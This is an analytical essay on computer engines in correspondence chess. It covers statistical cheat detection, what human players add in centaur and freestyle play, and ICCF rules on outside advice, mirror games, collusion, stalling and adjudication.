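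Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has a method that deals with this better. The slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describe a model that estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move in a position. It uses an engine's values for the possible moves and a few numbers for the player's skill, which correspond to Elo ratings. The only other chess knowledge it uses is how the engine's values change as the engine searches deeper.

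A tester can then compare the actual number of matches, M, with the number the model predicts. If p_i is the probability of a match on move i, and the moves are independent, the difference in standard deviations is

z = (M − Σp_i) / √(Σp_i(1 − p_i)).

CCLA's 70% limit treats two games alike if a player matches 18 of 25 moves, or 72%, in each, even when one result is much less likely for an honest player. Suppose the first game has ten easy moves, each with a 90% chance of a match, and fifteen quiet moves, each with a 35% chance. The model's expected total is 14.25 matches, and z is about 1.8, which is not unusual for a player with many games. If all 25 moves in the second game are quiet, the expected total is 8.75 and z is about 3.9, which honest players would almost never reach.

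This answers Nickel's point about equal moves and makes the blogger's point about quiet positions precise. Some of Nickel's objections remain, since the clock still provides no useful evidence and someone must still decide where a player's databases stopped being helpful. Ratings are also a problem in correspondence chess. A model fitted to over-the-board games will underestimate how well someone plays with three days for each move, so honest correspondence players could look like cheats. If the tester uses correspondence ratings instead, a player who has cheated for years will have a high rating, and engine-like moves will look normal.

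Regan's method has a longer record in over-the-board chess. 4NCL, a British team league that uses the model, says in its *Article on Fair Play* that FIDE and national federations have relied on the method in cases since 2011. Oxera's *Depiction of Computer move?* describes serious over-the-board tournaments using both statistical tests and security checks for earpieces and other electronic equipment. CCLA has no equivalent to the security checks because its players are at home.

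### Lichess and Chess.com

The two big playing sites, Lichess and Chess.com, also ban engines in slow games, which surprises some users. In the Lichess forum thread *correspondence games*, one player had assumed that correspondence chess was "no holds barred", found that the ICCF allowed computers, and concluded that the rules depended on the organisation.

The sites cannot see into a player's home either, but they have far more evidence than CCLA. Many people who play slow games on them also play hundreds or thousands of fast ones, and the site records how long they take over every move. A CCLA section gives its official six to ten games per player. In Vice's *Chess Grandmaster Maxim Dlugy Admitted to Cheating on Chess.com, Emails Show*, Chess.com explains that it feeds data from all its members' games into a tool that estimates the probability that a player is using an engine. Specialists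 review each report before the site closes an account.

Human review matters at that scale. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* puts the share of online players who cheat at under 1%. If 100 players in 10,000 cheat, a test that wrongly flags 1.5% of honest players will flag nearly 150 of them, which is more than the number of cheats. So the site needs either a much stricter test or further evidence on each person.

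Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the sites do this. In Quillette's *The Chess Cheating Epidemic* (2025), the chief chess officer of Chess.com, who helped develop the site's system, calls it "the most robust and accurate" in the game. The 4NCL article explains that the sites keep their methods secret so that determined cheats cannot work around them. It adds that the sites do not know most of their users, so they look for signs of a computer rather than for play that is too good for a particular person. A small league whose members have played each other for decades has some advantage in spotting the latter, but it has no specialist staff and too few games to be sure.

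Their advantage over CCLA is also smaller in slow games than in fast ones. A site can compare a member's slow games with their fast games, but honest players also play much better when they have days to think, so the site has to decide how much improvement is too much.

### Two kinds of event

Since CCLA and US Chess added events that allow engines, players who want to use one have been able to do so openly. CCLA tells players in its *Tournament Descriptions* to finish all their traditional games before entering an advanced section. The rule makes sense, because someone who uses an engine in one game will find it hard to leave it off in the next.

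Ratings can be a poor guide to results in advanced events. In ICCF's *CCLA 2024 Advanced Chess Server Championship Final*, a player rated 1595 beat one rated 2340. The Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.01. The result table does not show how the game ended, so the use of an engine, a lost connection or a missed deadline could explain the result.

CCLA is running a small test of Nickel's prediction that prizes would increase cheating in engine-free chess. *Tournaments in Play* describes the parallel tournaments that the league offered for the 250th anniversary of American independence in July 2026. Three traditional sections and one advanced section each had a first prize of $100. The prizes are small, but the 2022 rules would have required the league to check the winners' games before paying them, and that check is no longer required.

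The more prestigious titles have moved the other way. CCLA's Server Championship already allowed engines in 2022, and the league adopted ICCF rules for the 2026 event so that its games could also count for ICCF ratings. Its Postal Leadership, an annual tournament that dates from 1916, now allows engines too. US Chess has done the same with its Absolute Championship, an invitational event for thirteen of its top correspondence players. US Chess' *Check is in the Mail* (2026) announced that the 2026 championship would use ICCF rules, "which allow the use of computer assistance".

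The ICCF already rated the 2025 edition, when its rules applied to every event it rated. An early table in ICCF's *USCF/WS/2025 Absolute* shows one player with eight finished games, all draws.

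## What players added when both sides had engines

Simon Hradecky, who competed in a semi-final of the 27th world correspondence championship, kept hearing that engines had killed the game. He answered with three of his own games from that event in *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, an article in ICCF's magazine. Hradecky used engines himself and took it for granted that other players did too.

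### Hradecky's three games

Hradecky's game against Wladyslaw Król was heading for a draw. Hradecky believed that Król relied on Fritz 8, a popular commercial engine, although Król sometimes played a different move. Hradecky found a position that Fritz misjudged and steered the game towards it.

On move 40 Hradecky gave Król the chance to exchange rooks. The exchange was even in material, but Black would recapture with a pawn that then threatened to advance and become a queen. White had an advanced pawn too, but his king was too far away to support it and his other rook would have to hold back Black's pawn. Hradecky thought any human would see at a glance that White must not take the rook. Fritz rated the capture far above every other move, including the exchange of knights that would have drawn. Król took the rook and lost the game.

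Król could have saved this game without analysing the ending any better than Fritz did. Checking a second program might have been enough, since some other engines, including Chessmaster 9000, found the drawing line. Hradecky's task was harder, because he had to guess which engine his opponent trusted and then find a position that engine misjudged.

Against Joel Martín Clemente, Hradecky spent a long time on a line in which his knight attacked Black's queen and rook at once. The queen would move away, the knight would take the rook, and the game would end in a draw. Looking over his notes late one evening, he saw that he had examined between three and ten possibilities for each of his other moves, but only the capture of the rook for move 40. He looked for alternatives and soon found a queen move that won the game. It attacked another black piece and threatened mate, because the knight shut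 in the black king by staying where it was.

None of his engines had considered the queen move when analysing the moves before it, and their evaluations changed only after he played it. His opponent, Martín Clemente, seems to have missed it too. He had been taking several days a move, sped up to a few hours on entering the line, and slowed to two or three weeks after the queen move.

Hradecky blamed the way engines cut down their search. A middlegame position has about 30 legal moves, so searching every line 12 plies ahead means examining 30^12 positions, which would take Fritz 14,000 years at 1.2 million positions a second. If the engine follows only four moves in each position, it needs 14 seconds, but the winning move may be among the other 26.

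The 14,000-year figure is much too high, because skipping branches that cannot affect the choice cuts the time to about 20 minutes in the best case. But engines also save time by dropping moves that merely look bad, so they can miss a move like Hradecky's.

His third game, against Jaroslaw Sawiniec, went less well. Hradecky was spending almost all his time on a problem in another game when Sawiniec, playing White, offered a knight. The engines rated this move well below White's best. Hradecky's instinct was to take the knight. This would leave each side with one bishop, on squares of opposite colours, and such endings are often drawn because neither bishop can challenge the squares that the other controls. But he would also gain two pawns, and he thought that would be enough to win. A quick engine check supported this, so he took the knight. The game was drawn, with White's king moving back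 and forth between two squares and Black unable to make progress.

Hradecky thought he had been winning, but he does not show that declining the knight would have won. He added nothing on that move, because he and the engine both chose to take the knight. With more time, he might have seen that taking it was a mistake.

Later in the same game, he set a trap for what he calls a "postmaster", a player who just forwards the engine's top move. He offered his bishop with check. Every engine he tried rated taking it several pawns better than any other move, however long he let the engine run. But taking it would have drawn White's king away from a black pawn that was about to become a queen. By the time the king went back to deal with that pawn, Black would have won on the other side of the board. Sawiniec, playing White, ignored the bishop, moved his king towards the pawn and drew.

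This decision by Sawiniec, Hradecky's opponent, is perhaps the clearest human contribution in the article. According to Hradecky, an engine playing White alone would have lost, so the decision was worth half a point.

These games show that people could still make a difference when using the engines of about 2004, but not how often they did. Hradecky chose the games to make a case, and he does not say how often he found nothing to add to the engine's advice. He also gives few details of the settings or hardware he used for his engine checks.

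### Edwards's two novelties

Edwards, who later won the 32nd world championship, found some of his best moves before the game started. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes two novelties, or new moves in known opening positions, that he had prepared.

Edwards, playing White against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas, rated 2594, reached a position discussed in a 2014 opening manual. The manual gave castling as White's only move, and engines of the time evaluated it well because White would come out a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that the extra pawn was worthless, because each side would have a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and Black could block White's progress on the dark squares. He moved a rook instead, heading for an ending with rooks and opposite-coloured bishops that he judged to be winning. The win took until move 77, and most of it was too far ahead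 for the engines to calculate.

In 2017 Edwards used another novelty against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion. On move 12 he made a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece by force, but White has a winning bishop sacrifice at the end of that line. Lobanov left the line two moves before its end and still lost.

The sacrifice comes only nine plies after the novelty, a depth any engine of 2017 could reach in moments. The idea was probably hard to find because the novelty looked bad at first, so engines spent little time searching it. Edwards calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed", which fits this explanation. A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move. That suggests the idea was not widely known, although Anand may have known it and preferred something else.

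Edwards also chose these examples from his own wins. He does not say how many of his ideas the engine refuted, or how many opponents avoided his preparation. He places both games before neural-network engines arrived. In the world final, when those engines were available, his long manoeuvring against Sergey Osipov produced only a draw.

### What the players were doing

The two players' games show five skills that they needed to supply themselves:

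- They chose what to analyse. Hradecky noticed a gap in his notes, and Edwards gave serious attention to a move that looked like a mistake.
- They knew where engines went wrong. Hradecky knew that Fritz misjudged one particular rook exchange, and Edwards knew that an extra pawn could be worth nothing with opposite-coloured bishops.
- They planned further ahead than the engine could search, as Edwards did when he picked the ending he wanted some fifty moves before his opponent resigned.
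- They researched openings and looked for improvements on published analysis.
- They divided their time between games. Hradecky's draw with Sawiniec shows what a poor decision could cost.

Long-term planning mattered most in blocked positions, where pieces have few targets and an engine has little to calculate. In November 2003, Kasparov beat the program X3D Fritz over the board in a game with a blocked position. Harding thought it was the best game Kasparov had ever played against a computer. In a 2015 open letter, Nickel still listed choosing between attacking plans and defensive strategies among human players' core skills.

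Players could also tailor their opening research to an opponent. Wharam looks through opponents' earlier games for openings they struggle against and types of position they mishandle. Wharam's rating has slowly risen even as engines have become stronger. The rise doesn't show how much Wharam adds to an engine, because a rating compares a player with other people, many of whom may add very little.

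A few matches and tournaments have put a person with an engine against an engine alone, and their results are more mixed than the players' own examples.

### Nickel against six engines

One of the first matches in which both sides had engines took place in 2003, when Nickel, from Berlin, played six anonymous engines at once and could use computers himself. According to Fihankra Chess Collective (2004), a chess blog, the match began on 1 October, when his ICCF rating was 2585. His opponents included Fritz 8, Shredder 7.04, Junior 8, Hiarcs 9 and Chess Tiger 15.

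Nickel's *Das Fernschach lebt* ("Correspondence chess lives") reports that the engines had won the match, leading 3.5–1.5 with one game unfinished. Nickel expected a final score of 3.5–2.5 or, less probably, 4–2. Two of the people operating the engines announced online that correspondence chess was dead.

Nickel mostly blamed himself for not winning the match. His target of 4.5–1.5 led him to take unsound risks. Against two of the engines he played artificially to avoid a draw, expecting them to mishandle the resulting positions, but they coped better than he thought they would. He also chose his openings on the spur of the moment, published comments on the games during play, and had about 25 other correspondence games and a full-time job. He thought a less ambitious player would have had a better chance of winning.

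A loser's explanations deserve some suspicion, but the match had other problems as a test. Nickel wanted to learn how far a "postman" (the German debate's word for Hradecky's postmaster) could get in official tournaments. The match couldn't show this because the operators did too much. Each engine had an operator who concentrated on a single game and could use some chess knowledge to get the best out of the program. Some of the operators quarrelled with Nickel over how much help the rules allowed.

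Six games is also a very small sample. If two equal opponents draw half their games, the standard deviation of a six-game score is about 0.9 points, so even a 4–2 result would be fairly ordinary. None of the games reached a complicated endgame, where most people thought a correspondence player would have the best chances.

Nickel did better against Hydra, a special-purpose chess machine then running on 16 processors. The interview *Adams can beat Hydra* reports that he won two correspondence games against it after a six-month struggle. Counting those games and the five he had finished against the six engines, he scored 3.5 out of 7.

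Nickel also mentions that three of the engine operators had entered tournaments against correspondence players of varying strength and scored about 50% in 30 games. He did not know which programs they used or how much they intervened, but if they were mostly forwarding engine moves, a postmaster in 2005 played about as well as an average tournament player.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

Organisers had been holding faster games in which both players used engines since 1998. In June of that year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a match 3–3 at León in Spain, each using Fritz 5 with an hour per game. Kasparov called this "advanced chess", a name that CCLA later used for its own events with engines. Anand won the León event in each of the next three years and lost to Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. These matches provide little evidence of what the players added, because everyone had an engine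 and no engine played alone.

Freestyle chess gave a better comparison. Entrants could use any help, including several computers and several people, or leave an engine to play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight events, the first in 2005. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won that event with three computers, beating teams of strong grandmasters.

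Cramton's US rating was 1685, and Stephen's was just under 1400. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 would be expected to score about 0.01 points a game against a grandmaster rated 2500, so they cannot have won by understanding chess better than their opponents. *Freestyle Chess Tournament*, a forum thread, lists their programs as Fritz, Shredder, Junior and Chess Tiger. Stephen and Cramton's own report, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, says Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and a job working with databases. Their strength probably lay in running several engines well and deciding what to do when the engines' recommendations differed, though luck may also have played a part.

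Engines without much human help did badly in 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, failed to qualify from the main section. One engine running alone did reach the quarter-finals, where a grandmaster with a weaker computer outclassed it. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* noted that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and concluded that this combination was much stronger than far better hardware without human help. But that count means little unless we know how many titled players entered, because if they made up three quarters of the field, they did no better than anyone else.

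Later events were less clear. Nickel's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion* reports that three engines playing alone reached the tie-breaks of the third event but got no further. Nickel called Intagrand, one of the two entrants who tied for first in the main tournament, an "engine player", so it was not always obvious who counted as a human team. By 2007 an engine alone could lead the field. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reports that the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors, came first in the preliminaries of the sixth event.

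It then finished sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an International Master. Rajlich had written Rybka, so he knew the engine's weaknesses better than anyone and may have had a newer version than his rivals. *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* (Nickel) describes how a team that placed tenth in the preliminaries of the fourth event dominated the final. With so few rounds, it is hard to tell skill from luck.

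Regan, whose cheating model appeared in the last section, avoided part of this problem by looking at moves instead of results. His study *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the eight freestyle events with 849 by computers alone in the same years, each covering at least 100 moves. He evaluated them all with the engine Stockfish 4. The freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish, but their average error was slightly higher than the computers'.

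Average error is probably a better measure of quality than agreement with Stockfish, because a team that consults several engines may agree with Stockfish more often without playing better moves. But the computers with the lowest errors often had two hours for their first 40 moves, whereas the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds per move. So the teams came close to the computers' accuracy with less time. Regan repeated the study with Stockfish because many of the teams had used versions of Rybka, the engine he had used to evaluate moves in his earlier work.

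### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The best figures come from *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), which describes a tournament that Nickel directed that year. Thirty invited players played each other once, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, they chose whether to play as a centaur, entering each move by hand, or let an engine play automatically. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and engines had played each other 96 times.

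| Centaurs' games | Played | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| With Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Against Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Against Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Against Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Against Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to an advantage of about 40 rating points. The centaurs had White more often, though, which is an advantage in itself. Giving the two colours equal weight lowers the score to 54%, or about 30 points. With 96 games, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so we cannot rule out that the human players added nothing.

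Almost all of the centaurs' success came with White. Nickel concluded that they gained most by exploiting an opening advantage and had little to gain without one. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* gives an example. Alcala, a Filipino player, saw that his next opponent was an engine playing automatically. Its play was predictable, so he could prepare an opening that he thought engines handled poorly. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists him second, with 19.5 points from 29 games, one point behind Intagrand, by then a team led by Anson Williams.

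Cryptic was a private engine from Abu Dhabi that ran on machines with 16 or 20 cores per processor. Nickel thought this hardware probably explained why it regularly finished near the top of engine-only tournaments. Cryptic also made an even score in thirty games against centaurs. This fits the idea that a powerful enough computer could make up for the lack of a human partner, though thirty games are too few to be sure.

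The engines in this tournament, however, used opening books that their owners had prepared, and a good book was one of the main human contributions. The comparison therefore measures what a person added during the game and leaves out most of what people had added beforehand.

The centaurs also lost time operating their programs, while an automatic engine could keep analysing during its opponent's turn. They made clerical mistakes under the clock too. These handicaps don't matter much in correspondence play, where players have several days for each move, so the same people might have added more there. But an engine would also have had days to correct its mistakes.

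### Turgut's estimate and the 2017 tournament

Turgut had correspondence chess in mind when he responded to Nickel's open letter in 2015. In his comment, which *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* reproduces, he wrote that "until recently" a person could add 200 to 300 points to an engine's strength. He thought this advantage was shrinking as engines improved, but that a person with a computer could still score 70–80% against a computer alone.

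By the Elo formula, a 70% score corresponds to an advantage of about 150 points and 80% to about 240, so Turgut was suggesting that players' contribution had fallen by only 50 or 60 points. The remaining advantage is still several times the one in the 2014 tournament. Longer thinking time may explain some of the difference, as may Turgut's being a stronger player than many of the centaurs. But as a grandmaster, he had an interest in believing that grandmasters matter. He also did not say which games his figures came from, and he admitted that his theory might be wrong.

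A later tournament suggests that the advantage had almost disappeared, at least at faster speeds. Ozymandias's *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* includes a participant's table of results from a freestyle event after 20 rounds. Among entrants who had played every round, the top two were listed as engines, and three of the four entrants half a point behind them were centaurs. Centaurs together scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49%, which rises to 51% without the three weakest centaur entries.

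These totals include games between centaurs, which always average 50% and so hide part of any difference. Ozymandias also changed some results that he thought came from disconnections or mouse slips, and found several games in which the official records gave the wrong playing mode. None of this is likely to hide an advantage of 200 points. Around 89% of the games were draws, so players had little opportunity to add wins.

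Even the wins were not always impressive. Zor, the leading engine, won one game because an opponent repeated losing moves that Zor had beaten four rounds earlier. Ozymandias thought the opponent's owner, who also helped run the site, had been too busy to update its opening book. Five minutes of the owner's attention could have gained the opponent half a point.

### Hardware and patience

Some players and critics think that results depended on equipment all along. The blogger behind *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* argued that the better player would win an engine-assisted game only if both sides had identical hardware and software, which they never did, so the player with the better computer would win. The blogger attributed even clever traps to the computer. A player whose computer searches more deeply finds a surprising move that the opponent's computer misses, then offers a series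 of conditional moves leading up to it. The opponent checks each one with the weaker computer, finds nothing wrong and accepts.

As evidence, the blogger analysed a game from the final of the 26th world championship. After the known opening, all 25 of Vladimir Perevertkin's moves matched the engine's first choice, as did 23 of Christophe Jaulneau's 24. In his other move, Jaulneau advanced a pawn one square instead of two, which the blogger thought was a mouse slip. Jaulneau lost ten moves later.

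However, counting the moves that match an engine's is a poor way to measure what a player contributed. Hradecky beat Król by guiding the game to a position that Fritz misevaluated, and he could have done that using only moves that some engine recommended. In Perevertkin's game, the new idea came on the first move after the known opening. The blogger pointed out that an engine had to search very deeply before ranking it above the two usual moves. Somebody still had to decide to search such a familiar position that deeply.

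Hradecky had heard of one world champion with a "computer farm", and the blogger quotes a bitter rival's claim that another had a basement full of processors. Hradecky doubted that extra computers would help much. If an engine follows four moves in each position, searching one ply deeper takes four times as long. By his figures, a search of 17 plies took four hours, 19 took 64 hours and 20 took more than ten days. Sixteen computers sharing the work perfectly would therefore search only two plies deeper than one.

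His argument is weaker for engines that follow fewer moves. If an engine follows only two in each position, sixteen computers gain four plies. A single ply can matter, as the blogger found when a colleague's computer changed its first choice at 39 plies.

Letting an engine run longer costs less than buying better hardware, and it sometimes helped as much. The blogger describes an opening idea that the grandmaster Levon Aronian tried in 2014. A strong knight sacrifice was available a few moves later, but Aronian did not play it. Stockfish found it after 43 minutes, while two other engines that ran for 19 and 27 minutes did not. The chess columnist Lubomir Kavalek suspected that Aronian's helpers had switched the computer off too soon. Wesley So used the sacrifice to win a game the following year.

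A game from the 2014 freestyle tournament shows how patience and skill could replace each other. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check but played for an endgame instead, because his engines rated the two moves roughly equal. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the check and Stockfish took three. When someone entered the next few moves by hand, Stockfish found the key sacrifice in half a minute. Günes was playing with a clock running, so finding the win in time depended on choosing the right engine or the right line to examine. A correspondence player could have left an engine running overnight and had the answer by morning.

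Much of what centaurs added in fast games would therefore be worth less in correspondence chess, where an engine has time to find the same moves. Players could still add something in positions where a longer search did not help. Hradecky says his engines recommended taking the offered bishop however long they searched, so a player needed judgement to avoid such a trap. Such positions presumably became rarer as engines improved.

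Critics also doubted that correspondence titles reflected much chess ability. In the forum thread *Farce of Correspondence Chess*, terminator describes a player rated above 2500 who used Fritz 10, then on sale for under $17, and guesses that the player might have struggled to beat a weak club player unaided. The program's low price makes this a poor example of winning through expensive equipment. But over-the-board strength and correspondence strength could certainly differ. A poster on the discussion page *Arno Nickel* gave Nickel's over-the-board rating as 2100, nearly 500 points below his ICCF rating at the start of his match. The two rating lists cover different players and are not directly comparable, though the gap suggests that he owed his title to something other than the skills that win over-the-board games.

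A fair test would give both sides the same hardware and thinking time, and settle in advance who prepares the opening books. If 80% of games were draws, it would also need about 240 games to detect a 20-point rating advantage with reasonable confidence, as many as in forty matches like the one Nickel played.

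## Which duties stayed with the named player

The ICCF lets players consult an engine on every move but still requires them to choose the moves. In a code of conduct that its congress approved for use from January 2005, ICCF (2004) wrote, "It is expected that players will decide the moves for themselves." The code also barred having "someone else play your games", because the federation awards ratings and titles on the assumption that the people on the starting list, or approved substitutes, play the games.

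ICCF (2016) kept both requirements in its revised code. Neither version mentions engines, and "someone else" normally means a person. Forwarding a friend's moves therefore clearly broke the code, but a player who forwarded an engine's moves could argue that nobody else was playing.

Most of ICCF's 2020 rule book was binding, but ICCF treated the entries taken from the code as guidelines. In its firmer 2026 wording, ICCF tells players that they "must decide their own moves", but they may first consult any publicly available source, including engines, databases and tablebases. They may not discuss a position from a game in progress with anyone, except with their team-mates and captain in a team event.

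Read literally, "publicly available" leaves out a private engine like Cryptic, though the ICCF cannot see which engine a player runs.

### Choosing a move without understanding it

Even Hradecky's "postmaster" decides every move in a weak sense, because the player sees the engine's recommendation, could reject it, and enters the move on the server. The player also chooses the engine and how long to run it, and either choice can change the recommendation.

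A stricter rule might require players to compare at least two moves, or to have a reason for their choice besides the engine's ranking. The ICCF does not require this and could not check it, because a player who studies a position for ten days and then agrees with the engine sends the same move as one who copies the engine's top move after a glance on the tenth day.

A script that sends the engine's first choice while its owner is on holiday is a harder case. The owner decided to use the script but did not decide on any individual move. The ICCF allows consultation "prior to those decisions", which suggests a separate decision for each move, so the script probably breaks the rule. But it would send the same moves as the postmaster, and the only difference is that the postmaster clicks the button for each one.

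During play, the ICCF requires players to choose their moves but not to understand them. The postmaster can obey the rules without understanding anything, while a player who asks a grandmaster to explain a position in a current game breaks them, however well the player then understands the position.

### Mirror games

The 2016 code gave "mirror games" as an example of having someone else play for you. In mirror games, a player has White against one opponent and Black against another. The player waits for the opponent with White to move, plays the same move in the other game, then copies the other opponent's reply back into the first game, and so on.

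The two opponents are then really playing each other. The player in the middle gets either a win and a loss or two draws, for a total of one point. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 would expect about 0.06 points from two games against opponents rated 2400. Copying guarantees one point even to a player who knows only the rules, and it takes points from stronger players who might be competing for a title.

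The ICCF now classes mirror games as getting advice from another person, even though the opponents don't know they are giving it. Copying the opponents' moves takes no less thought than forwarding an engine's moves, which the ICCF allows, so the objection is to using other people's decisions rather than to a lack of effort.

Mirror games are also easier to prove than most kinds of outside help. The server records every move and its date, so an official can check whether the same moves appear in both games and whether the player received each move in one game before sending it in the other. The order matters because identical moves alone could come from the same opening manual or engine.

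The ICCF also limits the publication of unfinished games. A player who wants to show one online must have the opponent's consent, stay at least three moves behind the current position, and wait until all the player's games in the tournament differ from each other. Without the last condition, an opponent could find an identical game that was further ahead and see what the player was going to do.

### Second accounts and arranged results

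In 2026 the ICCF added a rule against having more than one account under clearly different names, "whether run manually and/or automatically". The ICCF suspends all of an offender's accounts, including the one in their real name, so they can't escape the penalty by abandoning an invented name.

Someone with two accounts could enter both in the same tournament and have one lose to the other. If most of the other games were draws, the extra half point might decide first place. An automatic account would also let an engine earn a rating, and perhaps a title, under an invented person's name. But the new rule covers only additional accounts. If someone automates their only account, officials have to rely on the older duty of players to decide their own moves.

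Two real people can also arrange a result. The ICCF defines collusion as conspiring to fix a game for someone's benefit, such as a prize, promotion to the next stage or a norm (a result that counts towards a title). A tournament director who suspects collusion reports it confidentially to the World Tournament Director, who oversees an investigation by an anonymous, independent panel of three. Arranged draws are probably harder for the panel to spot than arranged wins, because engine-assisted games so often end in honest draws.

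KSzGK warns that if an ending with seven or fewer pieces finishes with a different result from the tablebase's, the director may treat it as a behavioural issue. A player who loses a drawn ending may therefore have to explain why. The player may still have just been careless, because the rules allow players to consult a tablebase but don't require it.

### Hired helpers

Comparing a player's moves with an engine's does not help detect a human helper in an ICCF event. Players are allowed to use engines and a helper would probably use them too, so the moves would look like those of any strong player with a computer.

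*Van Dongen's Zugzwang* (2005), a page from an online chess diary, contains a suspicion similar to Harding's about Estrin. The diarist claims in one sentence that a grandmaster "operated" a leading correspondence player, and lists the pair after the Turk, a supposed chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The entry gives no evidence and no reply from either person, so it shows only that the suspicion existed.

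Even proof that a player employed a grandmaster would not settle such a case. The 2026 rules forbid consulting another person about an "active position", so paying someone to prepare openings before the games begin appears to be legal. Discussing the same position once it was on the board would be an offence. An investigator would need dated messages or analysis, or the helper's own account, to show when the help was given. A low over-the-board rating is not enough evidence, since a player's over-the-board and correspondence strength can differ widely, as they apparently did for Nickel.

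The older code barred players from having someone else play their games, but a player who listened to an adviser and then picked a move could claim to have decided personally. The 2026 rules close this gap by forbidding anyone to "even serve as consultant in an active game".

There are reasons to ban a grandmaster's advice even though a free engine calculates far better than any grandmaster. Hradecky and Edwards gained points by noticing things their engines missed, and a hired expert could do the same. Anyone can download Stockfish, but few players could pay a grandmaster to work on their games for months. A title would also be a poor guide to what its holder contributed if someone else had supplied the human part of the work.

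The ICCF has few procedures for enforcing the ban on outside advice. Its instructions to directors describe how to handle offensive messages, stalling, repeated draw offers and collusion, but not outside advice. Directors must deal with any allegation of cheating, and the general penalties range from a written warning to bans of two years, five years or life. The examples given for those bans are offences such as abuse, theft and abandoning games, so officials would have to judge how serious it is to hire a helper.

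### Time and stalling

The ICCF can enforce duties much more strictly when the server records whether players meet them. Players are solely responsible for moving on time, even if the server's reminders never reach them. Under the standard time limit, a player who stays silent for 40 days, plus a day's grace, loses the game even with time left on the clock. The player also cannot enter new events for 30 days, and another loss on time in that period extends the restriction to 90 days from the latest loss.

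Illness is only a partial excuse. If a player goes into hospital, a relative can ask the director to record any remaining leave, but the director cannot backdate it or reverse a loss on time that the server has confirmed. This is harsh on someone who was too ill to ask for help, but it spares volunteers from judging medical excuses and makes it clear that the player is responsible for the clock.

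Stalling requires more judgement. The 2004 code did not mention it, but the 2016 version warned players against extremely slow play in a clearly lost position, which players call the "Dead Man's Defense". One motive is to delay a loss until after the next rating calculation. The director must find both a lost position and a marked change in how the player uses time, such as:

- slowing to about 20 days a move for six moves in a row, in that game only
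- taking weeks of leave in one event but not in others
- repeatedly letting some 40 of each new 50 days run out before making more than a couple of moves.

A player who has taken a week over every move since the opening can keep that pace in a hopeless position, even if this annoys the opponent. The director can check the clock to see whether the pace changed, and can usually use an engine to help judge whether the position is lost. Engines therefore make it easier to apply the conduct rule against slowing down in a lost position, although they make the ban on human helpers harder to apply.

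The first penalty is a warning, copied to the player's national delegate. According to the ICCF, most players who get one resign. If a player continues, the director can deduct a small amount of time, such as two days, or a larger amount that depends on how much is left. For repeated offences, the director can recommend that the national federation give the player lower priority for future events, or that the ICCF suspend the player.

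The ICCF prefers to prevent bad conduct where it can. For example, after an opponent declines a draw offer, the server normally blocks another offer for ten moves, and a director can switch off an abusive player's messages. But the ICCF has no similar way to stop a player from telephoning a grandmaster for help.

### Substitutes

Team events are the main exception to the rule that one person plays a game from start to finish. A captain can bring in a substitute, who takes over the unfinished games as they stand. The substitute's rating may be at most 100 points above the original player's, so a team cannot bring in a much stronger player to rescue a bad position.

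The ICCF counts games toward the substitute's rating only if they improve it, and assigns the bad results to the player who left. The substitute cannot earn a title norm from the games. This arrangement makes it easier to find volunteers, who might otherwise refuse to take over losing positions, but it holds the original player responsible for the substitute's decisions, including blunders that cost rating points.

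If the original player has finished no games and has averaged fewer than ten moves per game, the newcomer can ask to become a "replacement" instead. A replacement accepts both good and bad results and can earn a norm. This is closer to ordinary play, since the replacement makes most of the important decisions.

### Explaining a win

The ICCF comes closest to requiring understanding when a game has to stop unfinished. This can happen when a tournament reaches its closing date or one game is holding up the next round. Each player then has 14 days to claim a win or a draw, with a possible extension of another 14. If both claim a draw, the game is drawn. Otherwise an anonymous player with a senior title or a rating of at least 2500 adjudicates.

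A player who claims a win must submit analysis to support it. Without analysis, the claim is treated as a draw claim and the player loses the right to appeal. The ICCF gives "the chess engine says I am winning" as an example of insufficient analysis. An engine's numerical score is usually not enough either, and even a clearly winning line of moves may need an explanation in words. A player who is a queen ahead should explain why the queen matters, because some positions are lost despite the extra material. The ICCF recommends a mixture of moves and verbal plans.

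These demands make sense because an engine's score can be badly wrong, as Fritz's was in Hradecky's game against Król. If a player describes how to make progress, the adjudicator can check that description.

Adjudicators may use their own analysis, but they should not find a win for a living player who has not presented one. They can overlook minor flaws in the player's case. If a flaw is serious, they consider whether the opponent could reasonably have found the reply that saves the game. If a player appeals, a second adjudicator makes the final ruling.

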